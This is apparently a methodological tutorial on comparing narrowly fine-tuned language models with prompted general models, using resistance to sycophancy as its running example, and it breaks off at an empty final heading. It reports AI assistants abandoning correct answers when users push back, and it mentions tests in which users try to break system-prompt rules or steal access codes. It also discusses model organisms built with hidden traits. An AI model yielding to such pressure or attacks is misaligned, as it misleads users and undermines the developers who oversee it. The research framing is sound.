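# Fair baselines for comparing narrowly fine-tuned models with heavily prompted general models

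## Narrow models, prompted models and the need for a baseline

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and writes by picking one token after another. Developers have two main ways of getting a particular behaviour from such a model. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the behaviour, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Prompting puts instructions or examples into the input without changing the weights.

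A narrow model is one fine-tuned from a parent model to show one target behaviour or do one task. A general model is a broadly capable model, often a frontier model, that people use without training it for the target behaviour. A good prompt might have achieved the same result as fine-tuning. The usual way to check is to compare the narrow model with a prompted baseline, which is the parent or a general model given instructions, examples or both that ask for the same behaviour. The value of this comparison depends heavily on how good the baseline is.

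### What training changes and what a prompt changes

During fine-tuning, an algorithm compares the model's output with the output the developers want and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the mismatch, repeating this over many examples. The changes stay in the model and affect every later conversation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the effect with one line of input, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only its initial training on raw text, names George W. Bush and then continues with Florida's governor, an executive order and a note on the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further as an assistant, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and stops.

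Lambert distinguishes two kinds of fine-tuning that matter for the experiments below. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict each next token of a sample answer. Preference fine-tuning works on whole responses and teaches the model which are better and which to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common preference fine-tuning method, learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

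Adjusting every weight takes substantial computing resources, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from Hu and colleagues. A layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a large matrix *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes *Wx + BAx* and training adjusts only *A* and *B*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or under 1%. Removing the added matrices, which form an adapter, restores the parent model exactly, making it easier to compare the parent with the fine-tuned model.

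A prompt can take several forms. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation and that the model should follow throughout, even when later messages conflict with them. In-context examples are worked cases in the input, such as a few short conversations in which an assistant behaves as wanted. The model picks up the pattern from them without any change to its weights. Whatever its form, a prompt acts only while it is in the input, which also contains everything the user writes, so the model can receive an instruction to stand firm together with a user's demand to give in.

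### The running example: keeping a correct answer

Many models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly will switch if the user replies that the answer is something else, which researchers call sycophancy. A narrow model for this case is fine-tuned to keep the correct answer, while the prompted baseline is a general model instructed to do so in its system prompt.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) gives a recipe for the training. It pairs each question with a second version in which the user states a preference for a wrong option, such as "5" for 2 + 2. The model's own response to the plain question is the training target. The training questions come from three question sets and the test questions from a fourth, MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. The test measures how often the model picks the option the user suggested, and a separate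 run on unaltered questions checks whether the model has become worse at answering.

General models are not neutral starting points for measuring sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, mostly of 7 to 8 billion weights, at successive stages of training. After a correct answer, the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models, which had only been through initial training on text, gave up 20% or fewer of their correct answers at nearly every level of certainty. The released assistants gave up more than half of the answers they were unsure of and between 6 and 52% of those they were most certain of. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, the assistants switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right. Part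 of a narrow model's gain may therefore come from undoing an effect of the earlier training of the released assistant it was built from, and the size of the gain depends on which assistant that was. The conversations lasted two turns and Yao and colleagues looked only at the answer letter, so results could differ in longer arguments.

The target behaviour also needs a careful definition, because a model that never changes its answers keeps the wrong ones as well as the correct ones. Yao and colleagues point out that even giving a model's answers a larger lead over the alternatives protects its errors from correction. The target in the running example is therefore to keep a correct answer when the user only insists, while remaining open to new evidence.

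### Three claims that one result can seem to support

A table with a high score for a fine-tuned model and a low score for a prompted one can look like evidence for any of these:

(a) The same-model claim: in one and the same model, training holds the behaviour better than prompting does.

(b) The best-available claim: the narrow model beats the best prompted model that anyone can currently use.

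(c) The impossibility claim: prompting cannot produce the behaviour at all.

To support the same-model claim, researchers need two copies of one parent model. They fine-tune one, put comparable effort into prompting the other, and run both on test cases not used for training or prompt-writing. In some of these cases the user must push against the behaviour, because the claim is about holding it under pressure and the two copies may look identical without that pressure. A prompted frontier model cannot replace the second copy because it also differs from the narrow model in size and earlier training, which could explain any gap in results.

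Supporting the best-available claim requires a comparison with several of those frontier models, each with a prompt developed for it. This is the claim that matters to a company deciding whether to train a model or rent one. It also goes out of date, because the set of available models changes every few months.

One working prompt in one model is enough to refute the impossibility claim. Failed attempts support it only to the extent that researchers searched widely across models, wordings, in-context examples and automatic methods of writing prompts. Even a long search establishes only the weaker claim that a given amount of effort found no working prompt.

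If the parent is one of the available models, the best-available claim implies the same-model claim for that parent. The reverse does not hold, because training can greatly improve a small model and still leave it worse than a larger one with a good system prompt.

A weak prompt makes all of these claims look true. Let the behaviour rate *r(m, p)* be the share of test cases in which model *m* shows the target behaviour under prompt *p*. The claims concern the maximum of *r(m, p)* over all prompts, but researchers measure the rate only for the prompts they tried. Those rates can fall short of the maximum but never exceed it, so, sampling noise aside, any error favours the narrow model. Careless training of the narrow model produces the opposite error. *MONICA* (2025) proposes a different way of reducing sycophancy and compares it with fine-tuning with LoRA and DPO on 2,000 preference pairs.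 A poor score for the fine-tuned model would be weak evidence of what heavier training could do.

The error from a weak prompt can be very large. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran eight current models through 390 conversations in which a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. A second model judged whether the assistant had given in or flattered the user. With a baseline system prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 64.4% of the conversations and GPT-6 Astra in 27.4%. With a prompt that told the models to put accuracy first and gave rules for holding a position under pressure, the failure rates fell to 7.4% and 3.1%.

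*FIGS* does not test a fine-tuned model, but a hypothetical one that failed in 15% of these conversations would beat all eight general models under the baseline prompt, where the best failed in 26.2%, and lose to six of them under the accuracy prompt. The choice of general model would also depend on the prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash came last of the eight under the baseline prompt, 22 points behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but drew level with it under the accuracy prompt. A researcher who picked the strongest general model before improving the prompt could therefore pick the wrong one.

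The accuracy prompt made Gemini 3.8 Flash worse at acknowledging what users had shared about their feelings or circumstances. On 110 other conversations that tested this, its failure rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8%. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a third prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth and tried it on four of the models. With this prompt, Gemini failed 24.9% of the sycophancy tests and 0.9% of the acknowledgement tests. Against this baseline, the imagined narrow model would beat three of the four and lose only to GPT-6 Astra, provided that it was no colder than they were. The third prompt's figures are probably somewhat flattering, because its writers tuned it by hand against the same scoring rules used to evaluate it. Still, the best prompt depends on everything the model is supposed to do, so researchers have to settle that before they compare models.

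### Following a system prompt is itself a trained skill

In the running example, the system prompt tells the model to stand firm and the user asks it to give way. Whether the model follows the system prompt depends on training its developer has already done. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) stressed that models learn to give the system prompt precedence through examples or rewards, not explicit programming, and that they learn this imperfectly. In one test, they increased the number of rules in the system prompt of a text adventure game from one to twenty, and the success rate of every model they tried fell towards zero.

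To train this skill, they then used the system prompts of 1,850 real assistants to generate user messages that either fitted or broke each assistant's rules. They fine-tuned several small open models on these and other data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The table shows the percentage of test cases passed by one of the fine-tuned models, its parent model and two OpenAI models of the time.

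| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (parent) | Same model, fine-tuned | GPT-4o mini | o3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealGuardrails, handwritten: users ask for things that fit or break the prompt's rules | 47.3 | 66.9 | 64.4 | 83.3 |
| RealGuardrails, distractors: the conversation holds demonstrations of unrelated tasks | 61.9 | 81.0 | 48.2 | 81.5 |
| System-Rules: users try to make the model break the rules of a game or security task | 54.9 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 93.5 |
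| TensorTrust: users try to steal or bypass an access code | 55.5 | 78.5 | 71.8 | 84.7 |
| System-IFEval: the prompt sets exact, checkable requirements | 66.2 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 93.8 |

The fine-tuned model beat both its parent and GPT-4o mini on every test, though its margin over GPT-4o mini on the handwritten cases was well within the statistical uncertainty. o3 mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored higher than the fine-tuned model on every test, though by only half a point on the distractors. If GPT-4o mini had been the only general model in the study, the claim that the fine-tuned model was the best available would have looked sound.

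All of these models received the same system prompts, and Mu and colleagues did not search for better ones, so the scores measure how well each model obeys a given prompt. They did try other ways to improve the untrained parent, including classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and amplifies the difference. In its best settings, this raised the parent's score on the distractors from 61.9% to 78.8% and cut the fine-tuned model's advantage there from 19 points to 2. On System-Rules, the advantage shrank only from 28 points to 19. Extra work on the untrained model can therefore nearly close the gap on one test but leave most of it on another, and researchers can't know which will happen without trying.

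Developers have since trained the skill much further. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini passed 82% of the handwritten RealGuardrails cases and 88% of the distractors. If the two teams scored the tests alike, the fine-tuned Llama, which had beaten OpenAI's small model of 2024, scored clearly below GPT-5-Mini. GPT-5-Mini's scores rose to 89% and 95% after reinforcement learning on conflicts between instructions of different rank, during which a second model kept generating new attacks.

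Quite artificial training data can have this effect. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) built 9,544 training cases in which the system prompt and the user each tell the model to process the other's text, for example to wrap the user's message in tags or to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. They trained two open models with LoRA and DPO to obey the system prompt. They then measured conflict resistance, which is performance when a lower-ranking message interferes divided by performance when none does. Across four sets of tests unlike the training cases, conflict resistance rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it.

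The large gains from prompting in *FIGS* do not extend to every kind of instruction. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), telling a model in the prompt which messages take priority helps little, and getting it to follow that ranking robustly is hard without additional training. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review, found studies in which system prompts resolved conflicts with only moderate accuracy and became less effective over long conversations. A likely reason is that the accuracy prompt in *FIGS* described the desired behavior in detail, whereas a bare statement of rank leaves the model to work out what to do. The effect of prompting also varies by model. *One Battle After Another* (2025) compared long conversations with and without a system prompt that set out the task. Gemini-3-pro scored 61.5% on a measure of robustness with the prompt and 52.2%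 without it, whereas Llama-4 scored about 2 points higher without it, in a sample of only 50 cases.

A prompted score therefore reflects both the quality of the prompt and how well training has prepared the model to follow it. Developers keep changing that preparation, so the score applies only to one dated version of a model. Mu and colleagues accordingly list the "2024-07-18" release of GPT-4o mini. Nobody can later check a claim to have beaten "GPT" or "Gemini" without such a date.

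### The parts of a comparison

To test any of the three claims, researchers first choose their arms, each a combination of one model and one method. The running example needs at least the fine-tuned model, its parent with and without the prompt, and a current general model with its own prompt. They then build the prompted baseline on a development set, the cases they may look at while writing prompts or choosing training settings, and record the prompt-optimisation budget, which covers everything used in the search. They stop at a plateau, where further search brings no meaningful gain on a held-out set kept for the final result.

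The test needs pressure conditions, which are versions of a case that add a reason or demand to abandon the behaviour, from a mild doubt to repeated insistence. It also needs headroom, a gap between the baseline's behaviour rate and the best possible rate, because the narrow model cannot improve on a prompted model that already keeps every correct answer. A reader can then work out whether the results of published work such as Open Character Training, which fine-tunes personas into open models, apply to one model, to the best model available at the time or to prompting in general.

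## Which models and controls to include

A gap between a narrow model and a prompted one can come from the training, the prompt, the choice of general model or a side effect of fine-tuning. Researchers can separate these causes by adding arms that differ in only one respect. The table lists seven arms for the running example of keeping a correct answer, with hypothetical behaviour rates. The short prompt is one or two sentences telling the model to keep correct answers, and the tuned prompt is the best one the researchers found for that arm's model.

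| Arm | Behaviour rate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, short prompt | 52% | Starting point |
| Parent, tuned prompt | 68% | How far prompting alone takes the parent |
| Narrow model, short prompt | 80% | Effect of training, with the prompt unchanged |
| Narrow model, tuned prompt | 84% | Whether a better prompt still helps after training |
| General model, short prompt | 74% | What a stronger model does with little effort |
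| General model, tuned prompt | 87% | What a stronger model does with serious effort |
| Parent fine-tuned on neutral data, short prompt | discussed below | Effects of training unrelated to the behaviour |

The narrow model beats the general model by 6 points when both have a short prompt, but loses by 7 when the general model has a tuned prompt. If one study ran only the first comparison and another ran only the second, they would reach opposite conclusions without any measurement error.

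With the parent model, training reaches 80% and the tuned prompt reaches 68%, so the relevant gain for the same-model claim is 12 points. A study without the tuned prompt would report a gain of 28 points, although prompting alone can provide 16 of them.

The narrow model also needs its own tuned prompt, because a company that trains a model can still write good instructions for it. Here a tuned prompt cuts the narrow model's deficit against the general model from 7 points to 3. Prompt tuning adds 4 points to the narrow model, compared with 16 to the parent. Adding the separate gains from training and prompting to the parent's 52% would predict 96% for the combination, which is 12 points too high.

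The gains from prompting and fine-tuning often overlap. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) found that, in chemistry tasks, each added less when the other was already good. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that improves prompts and weights together. Removing either the prompt or the fine-tuning part of its training objective lowered accuracy by only about one point.

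Combining fine-tuning with prompting can be worse than prompting alone. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024) introduced a procedure that tunes the prompt, fine-tunes the model on outputs produced with that prompt, and then tunes the prompt again. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) tried several such schedules on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three automatic prompt-search methods. Compared with prompt search alone, fine-tuning first raised the average score from 85.6% to 87.2% with one search method, lowered it from 84.8% to 83.1% with another, and barely changed it with the third. Researchers therefore have to run the combined arm, because they can't infer its result from the other arms.

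The two general-model arms can also score much closer together than they do in the table. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports experiments on a 50-problem mathematics competition, mostly with the open model gpt-oss-120b. No change to the prompt or solving strategy reliably beat the ordinary setup, which averaged 39.3, while switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered the score by 8.3 points. In *FIGS*, by contrast, a better system prompt removed most of the sycophancy failures. Much of the difference is probably because instructions can tell a model to hold its position but cannot supply mathematical ability it lacks.

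### Separating the method from the size of the model

Early comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning often changed the model along with the method. Several papers concluded that models prompted with in-context examples perform better on unfamiliar data than fine-tuned models do. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that most of this work prompted very large models such as GPT-3 (175 billion weights) but fine-tuned much smaller ones such as RoBERTa-large (350 million). The difference in size alone could have produced this result.

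Mosbach and colleagues used seven sizes of one model family, OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. All seven were pretrained on the same data, and the team tested each size with both fine-tuning and prompting. In the main experiments, both methods received 16 labelled examples. Because results depend heavily on which examples a model gets, the team drew ten different sets. They compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which does not assume that the two methods' results have equal variance.

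One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The examples came from ordinary collections of sentence pairs, and the difficult test came from HANS, a set built to catch models that rely on shared words. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. A second task, recognising paraphrases, was uninformative because only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the most common answer.

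Controlling for size had a large effect. With examples from the RTE dataset, the prompted 30-billion-weight model beat the fine-tuned 350-million-weight model on HANS by 9 points, in line with the earlier papers. But when the models were the same size, fine-tuning led by 12 points at 6.7 billion weights and by 11 at 13 billion, and the two methods were within 2 points of each other at 30 billion. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the methods generalise similarly and that both are unstable.

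These figures also depend on which checkpoint, or copy of the model saved during fine-tuning, was chosen. They come from the checkpoints that did best on ordinary sentence pairs. In some of their other results, Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints by their scores on the difficult test itself, and much smaller fine-tuned models then scored well. Choosing this way uses information from the test cases that should be reserved for the final result. A small development set would have been enough, since 50 difficult examples identified the good checkpoints almost as well as the full set.

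Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that even this comparison was only partly fair. They say a fair comparison needs a precisely specified task, equal resources for both methods and a measure that means the same thing for both. To meet these conditions, they invented languages that no model could have seen before, made of symbol strings that follow a grammar. They gave 18 open models the same strings, either as training data or in the prompt, and compared the two methods, each at its best settings.

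Ghosh and colleagues then measured whether the models gave grammatical strings a higher probability than near misses. Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language, but the two methods tied on different languages. They also found that some earlier studies favouring prompting had fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, which puts fine-tuning at the same disadvantage that a weak prompt gives prompting.

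A behaviour rate largely satisfies the requirement for a common measure because it counts what each arm wrote. Equal resources are harder to arrange. Ghosh and colleagues matched the data but not the compute. Fine-tuning uses most of its compute before deployment, while prompting uses extra compute every time the model runs, so a comparison at equal compute depends on how often people will use the model.

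### When the general model has already trained on the task

Models of equal size may still differ in how much their developers trained them on the kind of task being tested. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves. A developer may legitimately add exam-style questions to the training data or choose the data mix that gives the best exam scores. The resulting model does better on such exams without necessarily knowing more.

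They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. To separate the date of a model from the computing power spent on it, they fitted the formula

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*.

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in initial training, *c* is the point on the log scale at which scores start to rise above chance, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computing power. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

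Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from this training, which suggests the newer ones had already had plenty of similar training.

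The team also checked whether the remedy removes an advantage whose source they knew. Using only older models, they fine-tuned copies on the task data, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned both groups further on the same data, the gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

In the running example, the general model's developer may already have trained it to resist sycophancy. Its 74% would then partly reflect the kind of training that produced the narrow model. If the general model has open weights, researchers can add an arm in which it is fine-tuned on the narrow model's training data. If it also reaches 80%, the general model's lead over the parent would have come from differences that a little task training can remove. If it reaches 92%, its size or other parts of its training still matter after fine-tuning.

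This extra arm cannot replace the prompted general model, because a company choosing a model cares how it performs as sold. The arm is also often impossible to run, because many frontier models have closed weights. Where the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, outsiders may not know what the service does. Mosbach and colleagues left out GPT-3 for that reason.

An adjustment that takes less compute is to train a soft prompt, a series of vectors (lists of numbers) placed in front of the input. Training changes these vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for base models that can answer correctly but do not use the required format. According to Erkan's blog post on the method, the team trained ten vectors for about 80 steps, which takes a minute and a half for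 a model with 7 billion weights. The share of answers in the right format rose to between 90 and 100%, while accuracy judged without regard to format stayed flat.

For a behaviour such as keeping a correct answer, a soft-prompt arm would be an intermediate case between the parent with a tuned prompt and the narrow model. If it reached 79%, most of the 12-point gap between those two would reflect the difficulty of finding the right input, since the parent's weights would already support the behaviour. A result of 68% would be harder to interpret, because Erkan and colleagues deliberately kept their soft prompts too small to teach a model much. Researchers would also have to try longer soft prompts, which can have large effects. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, a forum post, describes using one to undo the chat training of a small model, TinyLlama.

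A soft prompt that works would not show that a written prompt can do the same, because its vectors need not correspond to any words and nobody can type them into a commercial chatbot.

### Controls trained on neutral data

Any fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to what it was meant to teach, such as shortening its answers or weakening habits from earlier training. The seventh arm in the table measures these effects by fine-tuning the parent on data unrelated to sycophancy, with the same number of examples, training settings and conversation format as the narrow model. If this control kept 58% of its correct answers under the short prompt, then 6 of the 28 points between the parent and the narrow model would come from fine-tuning in general, and the other 22 would come from the sycophancy data.

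The control works only if the neutral data are neutral. In a cautionary example from an informal project posted on a forum in 2026, the author fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 conversations with a helpful assistant to make a well-behaved control. A judge model rated answers to 26 questions, many of them requests for practical advice. It rated none of the parent model's answers as misaligned, but it rated about 5% of the control's answers as misaligned when the system prompt began "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and about 2% without that sentence.

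The training software had inserted the sentence into all 10,000 examples because the author had not supplied a system prompt. Fine-tuning can tie new behaviour to any text that accompanies every example, even if the text is unrelated to that behaviour. Two further training runs gave similar results. The effect is small, though, and three of the 26 questions accounted for nearly half of it. The conversations may also have included some bad advice, in which case the data were not neutral.

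Researchers can guard against both problems by saving the model's exact input, including any text the software adds, and by testing every arm with and without the default system prompt. A second neutral dataset from another source would show whether the control's result depends on the first dataset.

The side effects of training on a target behaviour can be much larger. Some of the clearest evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give an unwanted trait to study it. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* compares several published sets of narrow models, including Open Character Training, with the models they were trained from. Most kept nearly all of their MMLU score, but many became worse at following precise instructions and less consistent in their preferences. One model used its reasoning format correctly every time before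 it was trained to defer to users, but only 56% of the time afterwards.

Some of the models also repeated their training material. AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden traits, includes some that were trained on invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. Arcadia Alignment found that 15.2% of 18,584 completions by these models mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, another invented name in the documents. In a sample of 300 of these completions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt. When asked what had inspired the author of a book, one model answered that it was PRISM-4's way of communicating.

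Readers of the post disputed how much damage these results show. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained the models without reasoning and in a new conversation format, which probably explains the broken reasoning. Another commenter argued that models trained to be poetic or humorous should be expected to score lower on following instructions. Both are reasonable objections to calling the models broken, but the leaked training text is harder to dismiss. It would affect a comparison with a prompted model because a judge can use it to tell which model produced an answer.

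Results also depend on how researchers train the narrow model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the amount of data and the training settings until nearly all versions with the same trait showed it at similar rates. The versions still differed greatly in how easily detection methods could find the trait from the model's internal activity.

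Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models on answers written by the original models, again matching the behaviour rate. A tool for interpreting internal activity identified the trait 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the new ones, so narrow models with the same behaviour rate can be quite different internally. A broad claim about fine-tuning therefore needs at least two or three training methods, since a study that uses one method supports a conclusion only about that method.

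*The Model Organism Lottery* also includes prompted versions of the models, and training had a clear advantage in keeping the trait out of conversations that should not trigger it. The trained versions showed the trait in 0.14% of these conversations on average and 1.0% at most, while the prompted versions showed it in up to 12.5%, even though the team had revised the prompts. These models had only about a billion weights, and larger ones may be better at following an instruction that applies only in certain situations. In the running example, the equivalent failure would be rejecting a user's correction even when it comes with good evidence.

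Every arm should have scores for how often the model shows the behaviour, how often it does so where the behaviour is unwanted, and how well it does on tests of knowledge and instruction following. The prompted arms need these extra tests too, because prompts can have side effects, such as the loss of warmth in *FIGS*.

### Checking the judge

A program can score multiple-choice answers by comparing letters. Longer replies need a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether the assistant kept its position. The judge should not receive the model's name or system prompt, and it should see answers from all arms in random order. Differences in style may still affect its decisions.

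Suppose that a model really keeps its answer in a share *r* of cases. The judge recognises a share *s* of these and wrongly counts a share *f* of the other cases as successes. The measured rate is then

*m* = *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*).

If *s* is 95% and *f* is 5% in both arms, the ranking stays the same but every gap shrinks by a tenth, so a true difference of 6 points appears as 5.4.

Judging errors can do more harm when they affect one model more than the other. For example, the narrow model and the general model might both answer 80% of the questions correctly, but the narrow model's replies might be so brief that the judge recognises only 90% of its correct answers, compared with 98% of the general model's. If the judge never marks a wrong answer as correct, the measured success rates are 72.0% and 78.4%, a gap of 6.4 points between two equally accurate models.

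Checking the judge against people exposes this problem if researchers check each arm separately. People who do not know which arm produced an answer can label a random sample from each, and researchers can use those labels to estimate *s* and *f*. A single agreement figure for the whole study could hide the problem. Erkan and colleagues designed their judge's instructions using examples that people had validated. Szablewski and colleagues checked their judge against a set of reference responses and also ran it on untrained models, where it found the traits in only 0.02% of cases.

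### Repeating the training

The result of fine-tuning depends partly on the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples and the initial values in an adapter. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models with different behaviour rates. Testing one of these models on more questions measures its rate more precisely but doesn't show how another run would have turned out.

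The training run is therefore the unit of replication for a claim about a training method. Suppose three seeds produce narrow models with behaviour rates of 77, 80 and 83%. The standard deviation is 3 points, so the standard error of the average is 3/√3, or 1.7 points. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, from about 72.5 to 87.5%. Even if the other arms' rates were known exactly, the 6-point lead over the general model with a short prompt would be within the range of chance, but the 12-point lead over the parent with a tuned prompt would not. Five runs with the same spread would narrow the interval to about 76.3 to 83.7% and put the 6-point lead outside the range of chance too.

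Published work varies in how well it meets this standard. Mosbach and colleagues repeated their runs with ten sets of examples, and Ghosh and colleagues used three. Szablewski and colleagues trained one family of models with three data orders and found that the order mattered far less than the training method. They lacked the resources to repeat this for the other traits, and the trait they chose was hard to detect in any version.

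Prompted arms need repetition as well, because automatic prompt search also makes random choices. In *ClusterFewshot*, three runs of one search procedure on the same model and task scored 83.9, 85.4 and 89.0%, so a single run could have given a score anywhere in that 5-point range. Reporting only the best of several runs can overstate performance. In *Model Capability Dominates*, the best variant solved 41 of 50 problems the first time, then 38 and 34 when repeated. Its average was 37.7, below that of the ordinary setup it had seemed to beat.

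## Building the prompted baseline and matching effort

In the running example, a tuned prompt raised the parent model's behaviour rate from 52% to 68%. Researchers need to search for a prompt that good as seriously as they train the narrow model, and record the resources they use on each so that the comparison is fair.

### From one line to a full specification

The simplest baseline is a single instruction, such as "Do not abandon a correct answer because the user disagrees." This doesn't specify whether a user who offers a calculation is merely disagreeing, or what the model should do when the same objection comes a fifth time. A full specification would cover such cases. It might include instructions to recheck the reasoning when challenged, to change the answer only for a new fact or a specific error, and to stay friendly while explaining why the answer stands.

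Small additions to a prompt can have large effects. In *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026), a programming agent, Claude Code, improved the prompts of a system that answers questions from Wikipedia articles. On the cases used to choose between prompts, GPT-4.1-mini at first got 39.2% of answers exactly right. An instruction to answer briefly raised this to 65.7%, and a rule that the model must always give an answer raised it to 70.3%. Many of the original answers had been close but too wordy to match the reference. A narrow model fine-tuned on short reference answers would have learned the format incidentally, so comparing it with the general model under the original prompt would have made it look much better at finding answers.

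The most useful prompt additions differ between models. Kassianik and colleagues ran a separate prompt search for each of three models on a task that involves classifying software vulnerabilities by type of weakness. GPT-5 gained 4.0 points from rules about easily confused categories. An 8-billion-parameter security model gained 2.0 points from a single phrase about how specific the category should be.

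Worked examples show the model what the instructions mean. In the running example, some of them should show a user with good evidence and an assistant that changes its answer, because a prompt in which the assistant never does so may teach the model to reject every correction. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes Forge, a system that applies a similar idea to the cases an automatic prompt search learns from. For each type of failure, Forge writes cases that need the same correction, similar-looking cases where the correction would be wrong, cases where one changed detail reverses the right response, and cases with added distractions. Across eight benchmarks, prompt search alone averaged 64.2%. Adding randomly generated cases lowered the average to 62.4%, while adding all four kinds of cases, based on recorded failures, raised it to 72.2%.

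A prompt can also ask the model to reason before it answers, which gives it a chance to recheck a disputed point. But reasoning uses tokens, and the same token limit can affect two models differently. Kassianik and colleagues set a limit of 16,000 tokens per reply, which covered only visible text for GPT-4.1-mini but also included hidden reasoning for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini often gave very short or malformed final answers, and before any prompt search it scored below GPT-4.1-mini on four of six benchmarks. It needed a limit of 24,000 to 28,000 tokens and a high reasoning setting to become competitive. Researchers should therefore give each model enough tokens to finish its replies and report how many replies reached the limit.

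Kassianik and colleagues let Claude Code change the program around the model when it judged that better prompts would no longer help. On IFBench, which tests whether answers meet exact requirements such as mentioning a word three times, it added ordinary code to enforce the requirements. GPT-4.1-mini then scored 93.7%, compared with 54.8% using the best prompts from a method that could change only the prompts. A company that wants the behaviour by any means should consider such a system, but it should be a separate arm of the comparison because its score no longer measures what prompting alone can do.

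### One cycle of automatic prompt search

People who write prompts by hand tend to stop when they run out of ideas. In an automatic search, a language model proposes the changes and a program keeps those that raise the score. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method of this kind that later papers often use as the one to beat. Researchers supply a starting prompt, a scoring rule and two groups of development cases: feedback cases, which the prompt-writing model may read, and selection cases, which serve only for scoring. GEPA first scores the starting prompt on every selection case. Each cycle then has five steps:

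1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs the model with it on three feedback cases. In the running example, the model might keep its answer in one conversation and give in twice.
2. It collects the full text of the runs, their scores and written comments from the scoring program, such as "The user gave no evidence and the original answer was right."
3. A language model reads the prompt and this record and looks for the cause of the failures. It might notice that the model gave in both times to a user who claimed to be a professor.
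4. The same language model rewrites the prompt, perhaps adding that a title does not replace an argument. GEPA tests the new prompt on the same three cases and discards it unless the total score rises.
5. If the score rises, GEPA runs the new prompt on all the selection cases and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection cases.

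GEPA picks the next prompt to work on from a Pareto set. A prompt belongs to this set if it has the best score so far on at least one selection case and no other prompt does at least as well on every case and better on some. Suppose prompt A succeeds on cases 1 and 2, prompt B on cases 1, 2 and 3, and prompt C only on case 4. A drops out because B succeeds on the same cases and also on case 3. C has the lowest average but stays because it alone succeeds on case 4. GEPA then picks at random from the remaining prompts, in proportion to the number of cases on which each has the best score, so it picks B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4.

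Keeping C lets later rewrites build on whatever it got right. Agrawal and colleagues found that this way of choosing prompts raised the average score across four tasks by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always continuing from the best prompt.

This kind of search will exploit any gap in the scoring rule. If researchers in the running example reward the model only for keeping its answer, the prompt "Never change your answer" could score 100%. The development set and the narrow model's training data therefore both need conversations in which the user is right, and the score must count them.

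### GEPA against reinforcement learning

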